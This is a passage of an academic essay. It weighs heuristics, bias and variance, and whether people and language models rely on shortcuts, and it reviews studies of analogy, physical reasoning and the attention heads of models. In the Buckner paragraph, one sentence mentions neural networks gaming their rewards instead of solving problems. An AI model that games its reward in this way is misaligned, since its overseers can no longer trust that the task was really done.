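| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of city A (1,0,0) | 4 | 4 |
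| Size of city B (0,1,1) | 3 | 5 |
| Larger city | A | B |
| Take-the-best chooses | A | A |
| Tallying chooses | B | B |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best agrees with the weighted sum for every possible pair. A city that leads on the first cue is 4 ahead, and the other city can make up at most 2 + 1 = 3. If the cities tie on the first cue, the third cue, worth only 1, can't reverse a lead of 2 on the second. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the later cues together are worth 5, so they can outweigh the first and the two methods can disagree. Gigerenzer and Brighton report Martignon and Hoffrage's proof that, in general, take-the-best and the weighted sum agree if the cues have the same order by validity and by weight, and no weight is smaller than the sum of all the weights after it.

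The accuracy of take-the-best depends on both the cue weights and how often each pair of profiles comes up. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight profiles, which make 28 different pairs. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, take-the-best is right about 27 of these pairs and wrong only about A and B. Its accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0%, if A and B are the only pair that comes up, to 100%, if that pair never does.

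### Why ignoring information can help

In this example, take-the-best can at best equal the weighted sum, because the weights are known. A real learner has to estimate them from a limited number of cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a rule that ignores information can then predict better than one that uses all of it, even if information and computation cost nothing. They explain this with a standard result from statistics:

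total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

If many learners apply the same method to different samples from the same environment, bias is the difference between their average conclusion and the truth, and variance is how much their conclusions differ from one another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

Suppose the true weight of a cue is 1. Learners with small samples estimate it correctly on average, but their estimates have a variance of 4, so a typical estimate is off by about 2. Their expected squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, is 0 + 4 = 4. Learners who ignore the cue in effect set its weight to 0, so they are all wrong by 1, and their expected squared error is 1 + 0 = 1. They do better even though the cue they ignore matters. With sixteen times as much data, the variance of the estimates falls to 0.25, and it becomes better to use the cue.

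Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrated the same effect by fitting curves to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using samples of 30 observations. More flexible curves fitted the samples more closely, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted best. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 can't match that curve, but on average it predicted better than a polynomial of degree 10, which can.

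Heuristics have done well in similar tests on real data. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best and tallying with multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for every cue, on 20 data sets covering topics such as dropout rates in Chicago schools. Regression fitted the known cases best, but on average both heuristics predicted new cases better, and take-the-best was the most accurate. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to predict how take-the-best would do, experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to be 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

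Take-the-best also predicted city populations more accurately than a simple neural network, a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case, and two methods that learn decision trees. When the researchers changed its ranking to account for how the cues depend on one another, its accuracy fell to about the level of its rivals. The cues in these data do depend on one another, but ignoring this made the ranking less sensitive to accidents of the sample, which apparently mattered more than capturing the dependence.

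A rule can match the structure of its environment and still predict poorly. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested the two versions of take-the-best in an artificial environment where the cues were unrelated and fell steeply in importance, much like the weights 4, 2 and 1. The ordinary version has no bias there, but it predicted worse than the modified one because its variance was higher. In another environment, where the cues were strongly related, the ordinary version predicted better because its variance was lower. The three-cue example doesn't show this problem because the ranking of the cues is given.

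### Discarding or down-weighting

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that heuristics often beat regression but deny that ignoring information is ever the best policy. For example, with the cue whose true weight is 1, a learner can multiply the estimated weight by some number c between 0 and 1, instead of using it in full or ignoring the cue. The error is then (1 − c)² from bias plus c² times the variance of the estimate.

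| Multiply the estimate by | Error with a small sample (variance 4) | Error with a large sample (variance 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (use it in full) | 4.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0 (ignore the cue) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In both columns, the error is lowest when the learner multiplies the estimate by a number between 0 and 1, rather than using it in full or ignoring the cue. A Bayesian learner can find the best multiplier with a suitable prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about how large the weight is likely to be. If the prior is a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the estimate), which gives 0.2 for the small sample and 0.8 for the large one. But a learner with the wrong prior might multiply by 0.5 in the small sample and do worse than one who ignored the cue.

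Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying is what remains when such a prior becomes infinitely strong. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where X contains the cues and y the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalises large weights. A higher θ corresponds to a stronger prior that the weights are close to zero. Parpart and colleagues add the assumption that the learner already knows whether each cue counts for or against. As the prior gets stronger, all of the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become more nearly equal in proportion to one another. Only the proportions matter for choosing between two objects, so in the limit the learner just counts cues.

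Take-the-best requires a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues are related. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores the relations among cues, but not why it relies on only one of them. Parpart and colleagues produce that reliance by adding a rule that the strongest single cue decides.

They tested these models on the same 20 datasets that Czerlinski and colleagues had used. A prior of intermediate strength did best in all of them. On one dataset, of house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. When the models were given the direction of every cue in advance, regression also beat tallying. This suggests tallying's earlier advantage came partly from regression getting the directions wrong in small samples.

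Parpart and colleagues agree with Gigerenzer and Brighton that a strong inductive bias helps when data are scarce, if it suits the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite ridge regression as a method that often predicts better because of its bias. Parpart and colleagues' claim that discarding information is never optimal applies at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem without limiting the procedure for solving it, and it assumes a suitable prior. Someone with limited computing power or no good prior may still do best with a heuristic. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether people use heuristics at all, since people's choices might resemble take-the-best only because a more sophisticated strategy gives similar answers.

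### Do people's rules fit natural tasks?

It is hard to check whether a heuristic or a prior suits people's environment without knowing what that environment is like. Gigerenzer tested his explanation of the recognition heuristic by counting how often names appeared in newspapers, but nobody can count everything that people encounter. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to generate tasks. Because of the text the model has learned from, the statistics of these tasks may roughly match those of everyday life.

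Jagadish and colleagues asked Claude 2, a model from 2023, to invent about 10,000 tasks in which one quantity predicts another, such as calorie intake and weight, and to supply 20 pairs of numbers for each. About 75% of the relations were straight lines, and these mostly sloped upwards and passed close to zero. The researchers then trained a separate neural network on thousands of these tasks, until it could learn a new relation from a few examples without any further change to its weights. The training included no human answers, so if the network then behaved like people, it couldn't simply be copying their answers.

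The network resembled people in several respects. It learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, and when it had to predict values outside the range it had seen, its answers were too low in much the same way as people's. Jagadish and colleagues repeated the procedure for sorting objects into categories and for choosing between two options, and compared the resulting networks with people in 15 experiments altogether.

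The experiments on choice are the most relevant to heuristics. In earlier work by Binz and colleagues, people who knew which attributes mattered most, but not whether each counted for or against, relied on a single attribute. People who knew the directions but not the ranking weighted all the attributes equally, which is called tallying. Those who knew neither used a weighted combination. For each condition, Jagadish and colleagues trained a network on matching tasks, and the networks developed the corresponding strategies without having a heuristic programmed into them. The result supports the idea that the structure of the tasks determines which heuristic is best. It doesn't show that the tasks have to be natural, because networks trained on artificial tasks with hand-picked statistics developed the same strategies.

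Training on natural tasks made more difference in learning categories. In an experiment with six kinds of category, the average squared difference from human error rates was 0.03 for the network trained on natural tasks and 0.26 for one trained on artificial tasks. In a replication, Jagadish and colleagues estimated that their network was the best model for 43% of the participants, and that an existing model, which didn't use tasks generated by a language model, was the best for 41%. That difference is well within the margin of error.

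The invented tasks might also differ from everyday ones. Jagadish and colleagues told Claude that the request came from a psychologist who wanted to run a learning experiment, so some tasks may resemble textbook experiments. They did find similar statistics in collections of real data, which makes this less of a worry. They also acknowledge that people with limited abilities wrote the text Claude learned from, so the tasks could reflect those limits as well as the environment. Their conclusion that adaptation to natural tasks is "sufficient to account for much of human cognition" is a broad claim to base on 15 laboratory experiments with fairly simple tasks.

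### Heuristics that aren't shortcuts, and the reverse

A rule is a heuristic because of the effort it saves and a shortcut because of the cases in which it fails, so it can be one without being the other.

To decide whether 7,312 is larger than 7,298, most people compare the digits from left to right and stop at the first pair that differs, ignoring the last two digits of each number. This is essentially take-the-best with digits as cues, and it is a heuristic under Gigerenzer and Brighton's definition of heuristics as processes that ignore information. But it is not a shortcut, because it never fails for whole numbers with the same number of digits. A difference of one in any place outweighs everything to its right.

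A heuristic that fails after the environment changes isn't necessarily a shortcut either. Suppose the weights in the city example change from 4, 2 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2. Take-the-best now ranks A and B in the wrong order, but so does someone who adds up all the cues with the old weights. If adding the cues with the old weights was the intended rule, take-the-best fails only where that rule fails too.

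A rule can also be a shortcut without being a heuristic. Imagine an X-ray classifier that uses everything on a scan, including the metal token that identifies the hospital, and weights each feature optimally for the hospitals it trained on. It isn't a heuristic, because it discards no information and skips no computation. It is still a shortcut, because it could fail at a new hospital where the intended rule, which ignores everything but the lungs, would succeed.

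Many rules are both heuristics and shortcuts. Judging distance by sharpness saves effort, but it fails in fog, when pacing out the distance would still work. The two labels require different evidence, though. Researchers have to show that a rule leaves something out before they can call it a heuristic, and they have to find cases that it gets wrong and the intended rule gets right before they can call it a shortcut. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments provide both kinds of evidence about people. The successes of take-the-best provide only the first kind, so they can't show that people rely on shortcuts.

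## The argument that all cognition relies on shortcuts

There is also an argument that people must rely on shortcuts, whatever the experiments find. Any mind with limited time and data has to cut corners, so the shortcuts of language models are nothing special. People who argue this way tend to state only part of the case. In full, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. No finite system can compute the best answer to most real problems.
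2. No learner can generalise from finite data without an inductive bias.
3. A rule that approximates the best answer, or leans on such a bias, is a shortcut.
4. People and language models are finite learners.
5. Therefore, both rely on shortcuts.
6. Therefore, their shortcuts do not differ in kind.

### What the premises establish

Premise 1 is Simon's point about chess, and it also holds for much more ordinary problems. A courier with 20 deliveries can make them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to try them all. Faster methods can solve the problem for 20 deliveries, but even these become too slow when there are enough deliveries.

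However, critics of language models mostly cite errors on problems where the exact answer takes little work to find. Checking the last digit is enough to tell whether 798 is odd, and the HANS sentences don't require a long search either. People and models may carry over rules that save effort on hard problems to easy ones, but that is a claim about how they acquire their rules, and it needs separate evidence.

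Premise 2 is also true, and the no-free-lunch theorems make it precise. But a bias can lead a network toward the intended solution or away from it, and without any bias, nothing would have led a network to sort the stars and moons by shape.

Premise 4 is true, but people and models learn from very different amounts of language. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, put the training text of the largest models of early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens, while a child hears about 36.5 million words in five years, a ratio of roughly 350,000 to 1. This count leaves out what children learn by looking and touching. Even so, a learner with so much less language needs a stronger or better-suited bias to learn a language at all. Together with premise 2, this is a reason to expect people and models to settle on different rules.

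### A word that covers everything

Premise 3 defines "shortcut" too broadly. An engineer who uses 3.1416 for π is approximating, and a network that sorts stars and moons by shape relies on an inductive bias just as much as one that sorts them by location. If approximations and inductive biases both count as shortcuts, then so does every intended solution learned from examples, and "both rely on shortcuts" means little more than "both learned from limited data", which is already premise 4.

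The conclusion sounds more substantial than it is because "shortcut" usually implies a rule that fails its user. The argument works only if the word changes meaning partway through.

| Meaning of "shortcut" | Is premise 3 true? | Would step 5 answer the critics? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that saves effort or leans on a bias | Yes, by definition | No, since critics don't object to saving effort |
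| A rule that fails on unfamiliar cases that the intended rule would handle | No: comparing whole numbers digit by digit saves effort and never fails | Partly, since people would have the same fault |

### From a shared label to a shared process

Even if people and models both used rules that fail on unfamiliar cases, step 6 wouldn't follow. A weather service that simulates the atmosphere on a coarse grid and a farmer who relies on the proverb "red sky at night" both approximate, and both are sometimes wrong. But only the weather service can work out what would happen if the sea were two degrees warmer. Step 6 would also imply that a person is the same in kind as a program that copies its answer from the most similar stored case, because that program is a finite learner too.

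Defenders can make a stronger argument by dropping premise 3 and starting from the critics' own standard. Suppose any system that makes a certain kind of error doesn't reason. If people make that kind of error, then they don't reason either. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so the error can't show that a system doesn't reason.

This version is valid whatever "shortcut" means, but it assumes that people and models make the same sort of error, which only experiments can establish. It removes one argument against the models without showing that they reason, let alone that they reason as people do. Critics can respond by narrowing the standard, for instance to errors that persist after someone has pointed them out. Defenders then have to look for errors like that in people.

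To get back to step 6, defenders of the argument would have to show that people and models use the same procedure. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that they do.

### Translating Jabberwocky

Their experiment takes its name from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They replaced most or all of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with random but pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "in", and endings such as "-ed". Then they asked a language model to translate the result into ordinary English. "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model, given the rest of the equally garbled passage, translated as "He dragged a spare chair".

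In a passage about American law, Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the point that federal law overrides state law, but gave an example about cigarettes instead of medical devices. The passage came from a published paper, so the model might have seen it in training. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas therefore also used a sports article on the day it appeared. Gemini correctly turned "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "88 receptions for 884 yards" and recognised a one-year contract worth $12 million. But it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into years of "steady growth".

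A third passage was an online post by someone who wondered whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about the safety of the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether a Dutch smoked meat counts as raw, and replaced pork with beef.

The most extreme test replaced every content word of the legal passage with BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the main point and even named Massachusetts, the state in the original. Nothing in the blanked passage points to Massachusetts, so the model presumably supplied the name from memory of this passage or a similar dispute.

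These are hand-picked examples. The researchers also compared 150 other passages with their translations, using an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that they call rough, but they left the full results for a later publication. They believe people do worse, but they give no scores for people.

Still, a model couldn't do this by looking up memorised sentences, because the sentences are new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reverses the task by having models write a 20-sentence story in English, but with invented words replacing, for instance, all the main verbs.

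The translations rely on an ability close to the shortcut that Shaib and colleagues found, in which a model uses a sentence's grammar as a clue to its subject. Gemini must have done something similar to recognise American football in a text with almost no football vocabulary left, though the numbers also helped. Grammar is among the best clues to a text's subject when the words are missing, but it can be a distraction when they are present.

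Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain the results by saying that people and models both know a language as a large collection of patterns. Some are fixed idioms, such as "kick the bucket". Others are templates with open slots, such as the one shared by "Lisa bought Mary a book" and "Mike showed Astrid a picture". They think everyday reasoning works the same way. For example, adults who agree that every three-sided polygon is a triangle often leave out triangles with unequal sides when asked to pick out triangles. The researchers accept that people can also reason rigorously, but credit this largely to tools such as numerals, diagrams and language itself.

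Their phrase for this view, "pattern matching all the way down", risks the same fault as premise 3. A template that takes any noun in its slots is already close to the abstract structure that others call a world model. If such templates count as patterns, the phrase fits systems with or without world models. The claim is more informative if a pattern includes the particular things a problem is about. It then predicts that people and models will both do worse when unfamiliar objects replace familiar ones, which experiments can test.

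### Double standards

*A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) defends language models against "Justaism", the habit of dismissing them as "just" something simple. Some critics argue, for example, that a model trained to predict the next token can't be doing anything as complex as thinking. Hussain and colleagues reply that a simple objective can produce a complicated system, and that by the critics' reasoning people would be "just next-child producers", since evolution favoured whatever left more descendants.

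The other form is that a machine can't think because thinking is by definition human. Hussain and colleagues consider this logically valid but needlessly restrictive. Research on animals made progress when scientists began to apply concepts that had seemed uniquely human, such as self-awareness.

Neither reply answers the argument from shortcuts. Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt research that finds specific failures, because it limits the abilities one can ascribe to models without denying those abilities outright. Their complaint applies better to defenders of the models who say that people are just pattern matchers too. These defenders dismiss human reasoning in the same way, without specifying what people would need to do for it to count as more than pattern matching.

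The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to credit animals with humanlike abilities whatever they do. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, who studies insects, illustrates it with bumblebees that watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a sugar reward. The bees then moved the nearest ball, although the demonstrator had used one further away. This is more than copying, but Gilestro says people still object to such findings by saying that insects merely follow reflexes.

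The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for comparing animals or machines with an inflated picture of what people can do. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (2021), he applies it to four complaints about neural networks. One is that the networks game their rewards instead of solving the problem, and he answers that humans are "notorious reward-hackers" too.

But Buckner explicitly leaves out language, poor transfer to very different tasks, and the confusion of causes with correlations, which are the main subjects of the dispute over language models. He expects the same bias to affect discussion of these subjects, but it may not explain the critics' conclusions. Anyone who alleges a double standard needs to know how people do on the same test. In the car-wash experiment by Li and colleagues, the best model scored about the same as the human raters, so anyone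 who counts that model's remaining errors against it should treat the raters' errors the same way.

Gilestro treats unequal standards as a symptom, since there may be a good reason for them in a particular case. He considers it more telling when a sceptic can't name any evidence that would change their mind. The same test is awkward for the six-step argument, because its conclusion follows from people and models being finite, so no model's errors, however strange, could count against it.

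### Models of the world

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) describes minds as computationally limited and human inference as approximate, so by premise 3 his own theory is about shortcuts. He can still reject step 6, because he thinks the approximation happens inside a world model that people build for the situation.

His main example is a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. It reconstructs the blocks in three dimensions from a picture, then runs a rough physics simulation of the next few moments. Its predictions closely match people's judgments, although nobody trained it on towers that had stood or fallen. The same method also predicts how people answer when asked whether bumping a table would knock more red or more yellow blocks to the floor. A system that relied on a rule such as "tall towers fall" would have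 to learn another rule for the new question.

In another version, people read a description of the table, and a language model translated the same description into code for the simulation. The simulation predicted people's answers almost as well as it had with pictures. By contrast, Tenenbaum cites a study from January 2025 in which language models that accept images could name the colours of blocks but did poorly at matching people's judgments of whether a stack was stable. That result may not hold for newer models.

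Tenenbaum and his collaborators have also tried this approach on sports. People read the results of contests such as canoe races and judged how strong each athlete was. They then learned an unexpected fact, such as that one athlete had a stomach virus. A program that wrote its own small model of the contest, and extended it to include the new fact, came closer to people's judgments than a language model reasoning in words did.

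Tenenbaum calls these results preliminary. Scientists wrote at least part of the code for the earlier models, and he doesn't claim to know how anything like it gets into people's heads. A close match between a model's answers and people's also doesn't prove that people run simulations. Even if they do, a system without simulations might still succeed. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about vision in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, arguing that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for tasks that others thought required them.

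The two sides are closer than they appear from their slogans. In the sports program, a language model retrieves what seems relevant and builds the small model from it. Tenenbaum suggests that people likewise build their models from fragments they remember from similar situations. This could explain why people did worse on the compass puzzle when Studdiford and Lupyan replaced Chicago with a painting. On this account, people use pattern matching to choose what goes into the model, and the two sides disagree about whether what people do next still depends on the particular objects.

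### Beliefs ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg argue instead that people differ from language models because they can hold a belief that goes beyond the available data, which leads them to look for new data. Their example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly and concluded that people couldn't either. Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in public only nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The evidence was against the Wrights, but their belief that flight was possible led them to separate the problems of lift, propulsion and steering and to run experiments on each.

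Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. They argue that, if asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, the model would call it delusional because nearly all of the texts contradicted it.

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the flight example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines have also persisted against the evidence, and they were wrong. The 1633 example compares a language model with Galileo, although most educated people at the time would have given the same answer as the model. This looks like anthropofabulation, the mistake of judging machines against an inflated view of human performance.

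Felin and Holweg's 2024 claim that a language model judges truth by how often a statement appears is also out of date. Hussain and colleagues note that developers now also train models with rewards based on fixed rules, which can favour a correct answer over a common one. Felin and Holweg limit their claims to the systems that existed when they wrote.

A defender of the six-step argument could call the Wrights' belief a strong inductive bias, which premise 2 allows for. But the Wrights also acted on their belief to get data that nobody had. A model that only answers questions can't do this, though one that can run programs and receive the results can test some of its guesses, so the difference between models and people may depend partly on what people connect the model to.

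### Competence and performance

An error is evidence of a missing ability only if nothing else caused it. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" despite knowing that it should be "swam".

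Removing an obstacle to performance can show whether the competence is there. Babies drop their toys, which could suggest that they don't know things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at an object resting on a surface. They apparently know something about gravity but lack the control to hold on to the toy. The same approach can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

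Firestone argues that machines deserve the same treatment, and some failures of language models do resemble those of the babies. For example, the models that were misled by Wu and colleagues' impossible requests often had the relevant knowledge. Tenenbaum mentions that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored perfectly on a hard contest for high-school students but below 75% on one for third and fourth graders. He takes such gaps as a sign that something is missing from the models. They could also come from an obstacle unrelated to mathematics, such as trouble reading a diagram, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

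In practice, the distinction is a better defense of people than of models, because psychologists know more about people's limits. They can measure someone's working memory in one task and use it to predict which long sentences will give that person trouble in another. With a model, it is easy to invent the obstacle after seeing the error. Someone could say that GPT-4 knew how to count to 29 but that a preference for common numbers such as 30 interfered. One test would be to have the model number the items as it counts. If it then did as well with 29 as with 30, the explanation would be more convincing, although a critic could object that the written numbers had supplied part of the ability, as they do for a person counting with a pencil.

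The distinction also applies to correct answers, where it counts against models more often than against people. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a blog post, warns that test questions often end up in a model's training data. Even if they don't, a model may be able to piece together an answer from similar questions in that data. A student can do this too, but models are trained on trillions of words, far more than any student has read. A fair tester would therefore treat a right answer to a published question as weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person.

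## Whether people and language models make the same errors

We can excuse a language model's errors by pointing to human errors only if the two are of the same sort. Overall scores can't show whether they are, so researchers look at which questions people and models get wrong, and at how both respond when someone changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Errors from the textbook

Some of the first comparisons used logic puzzles. One invalid argument is that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that cats are flowers. People accept invalid arguments more often when they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen and colleagues, revised 2024) found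 the same tendency in language models. Suri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 also showed several biases known from research on human judgment, including anchoring.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested are several generations old. Psychologists have also described the biases in many articles and textbooks, often with the original questions and the typical wrong answers, so a model trained on these texts could give those answers without having the biases.

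### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan avoided this problem by writing 433 new questions about everyday events. Each describes a short scene with a gap and offers two ways to fill it. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The soup isn't on the stove, so the intended answer is "colder". Another version asks for the cause instead, by stating that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove and asking where the soup was. People usually answered this version correctly but often failed when they had to predict the outcome.

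The researchers recruited 162 people online in January 2025 and excluded 20 who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast. The remaining 142 were right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Studdiford and Lupyan also tested 46 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-5.2. For the 42 models with published weights, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the right and wrong words. Their measure, the logit difference, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right word's probability to the wrong word's. It is zero if the two words are equally probable and negative if the wrong word is more probable.

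Google's gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model, matched the human answers best. The table compares it with people on eight of the eleven question types.

| Type of question | People's accuracy | Gemma's average preference for the right word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compass direction of a nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass direction of a distant object | 64% | −2.5 |
| Nearby object to the left, right, front or back | 67% | 1.3 |
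| Action that doesn't move the object in question | 70% | −1.0 |
| Distant object to the left, right, front or back | 75% | 4.5 |
| Action that doesn't change the object's state | 79% | 2.7 |
| Action that moves the object | 88% | 12.0 |
| Action that changes the object's state | 92% | 15.7 |

The questions fall in almost the same order in both columns. Over all eleven types, with outcomes and causes counted separately, the correlation is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. But a correlation can be high even when the overall levels differ. On compass directions of nearby objects, people were right slightly more than half the time, whereas gemma-4-12b typically assigned the wrong word more than a thousand times the probability of the right one.

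The figures also cast doubt on Studdiford and Lupyan's explanation of the Chicago and painting puzzles. If people did worse with the painting because it suggests an indoor scene, where they think in terms of left and right, then questions about left and right should be easier with nearby objects. They say this happened, but they report accuracies of 67% for nearby objects and 75% for distant ones. Distant objects were easier in both cases, so the difference may have little to do with indoor scenes.

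### Coffee and stew

Studdiford and Lupyan then wrote sets of questions that differed in only one object. When Ali turned on the stove while some coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% answered correctly when the coffee was replaced with stew. Gemma-4-12b's answers depended even more on the object, but the correlation between its accuracy and people's on these questions was only 0.40. The higher correlation of 0.89 was between averages over many questions, which don't show disagreements about individual ones.

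Guessing can't explain a figure below 1%, since it would produce about 50%. Nearly everyone must have understood the question about stew the same way, though perhaps not as the researchers intended. People heat stew in a pot on the stove, but they usually drink coffee from a cup. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume the writer mentioned it because Ali is about to heat the stew. "Warmer" is then a reasonable answer. The result still shows that content strongly affects people's answers, but it's weaker evidence that they reason badly.

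To find out whether people had been careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested another 70 people, showed them again the questions they had missed, and asked them to justify their answers. The correlation between people's accuracy the first and second times was 0.60, and the odds of a wrong answer were 3.84 times as high after an earlier wrong answer as after a right one. (The paper describes repeating only the questions that people had missed, so it isn't clear where the right first answers came from.) Because people tended to repeat their errors, carelessness can't explain most of them. But someone who had understood the question about stew in the unintended way would also repeat the answer and defend it.

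The best models did better than people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the main set of questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their answers resembled people's less than those of gemma-4-12b, which got 61%. This is partly because a model that makes few errors has few that could match people's. The measure was also cruder for these two models, because Studdiford and Lupyan could only record whether each answer was right. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote longer reasoning for questions that people got wrong more often, which suggests that those questions were harder for it too. Still, the argument that people make the same mistakes is a better defense of gemma-4-12b than of GPT-5.2.

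### Inside the models

Similar errors can come from different procedures, so Studdiford and Lupyan also examined how the models arrived at their answers. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word of a text to another.

To classify a head, they took a question, such as one in which a painting is north of Ali, and wrote two kinds of variant. Changing "north" to "south" alters the relation and therefore the right answer. Changing the painting to a mountain alters only the content. They then ran the model on the original question but replaced one head's output with its output on a variant. They counted the head as content-sensitive if the output from the mountain question changed the model's preference more than the output from the "south" question did, and as abstract if it changed the preference less.

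Removing just a few of the most content-sensitive attention heads from gemma-4-12b, by setting their output to zero, made its answers much less like people's. Removing the most abstract heads had less effect than removing heads at random. The same pattern appeared in the combined results of 15 models.

However, removing content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance may just be due to damage. These heads tend to be in the network's early layers, and the later layers depend on their output. The randomly chosen heads came from the whole network, so removing them doesn't show what removing other early heads would have done.

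The experiment is reasonable evidence that gemma-4-12b answers like a person because it is sensitive to content, even though it also has abstract representations of the same relations. The experiment did not intervene on the participants' brains, so the conclusion that people also match patterns rests on the similarity between their answers and the model's. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract structure too, and that someone who gets the painting question wrong can reconsider and see the mistake. They couldn't inspect the best models, which may work differently.

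### Copied errors

Writing new questions doesn't completely rule out copying. People know from experience that stew goes on the stove, and they write about it. A model can learn the association from their writing and give the same answer without the experience.

Studdiford and Lupyan tested a simple version of this explanation. They controlled for how common the word sequences in each question are and how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, a small, older model. The newer models' preferences still predicted people's accuracy. But GPT-2 is a poor measure of what a much larger model can learn from text, so the newer models could have learned the errors from text in some subtler way.

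Participants in online studies can also copy a model's answers by pasting the questions into a chatbot. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate group of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's and found none.

A model can make the same error as people without having copied it from them. The networks that Jagadish and colleagues trained never saw a human answer, yet they made some of the same errors as people, apparently because they had adapted to similar tasks. So when a language model and people make the same error, the cause could be copying, similar tasks or a similar procedure, and the match alone doesn't show which. Differences are easier to interpret, because a model can hardly have copied an error that people don't make.

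### Altered analogies

People and language models have shown some clear differences on analogy problems. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become? Most people answer *ijkm*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved most types of these problems better than the average student.

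Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with invented alphabets. Some had a few letters rearranged, and others used symbols instead of letters. Both people and models saw the new alphabet with each problem. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. The gap between people and models shrank on harder problems. On the hardest, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%.

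Lewis and Mitchell also used number puzzles, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid with rows such as 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a gap. The gap is normally at the bottom right, but they also put it elsewhere, and in another version they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Version of the puzzle | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap at the bottom right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
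| Gap in a random position | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% | 79% |

Replacing the digits made almost no difference to people or models, so the models weren't simply recalling familiar numbers. Moving the gap affected only the models. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout. When the gap comes last, the answer is also the natural continuation of the text, which may have made the original puzzles easier for a system trained to continue text.

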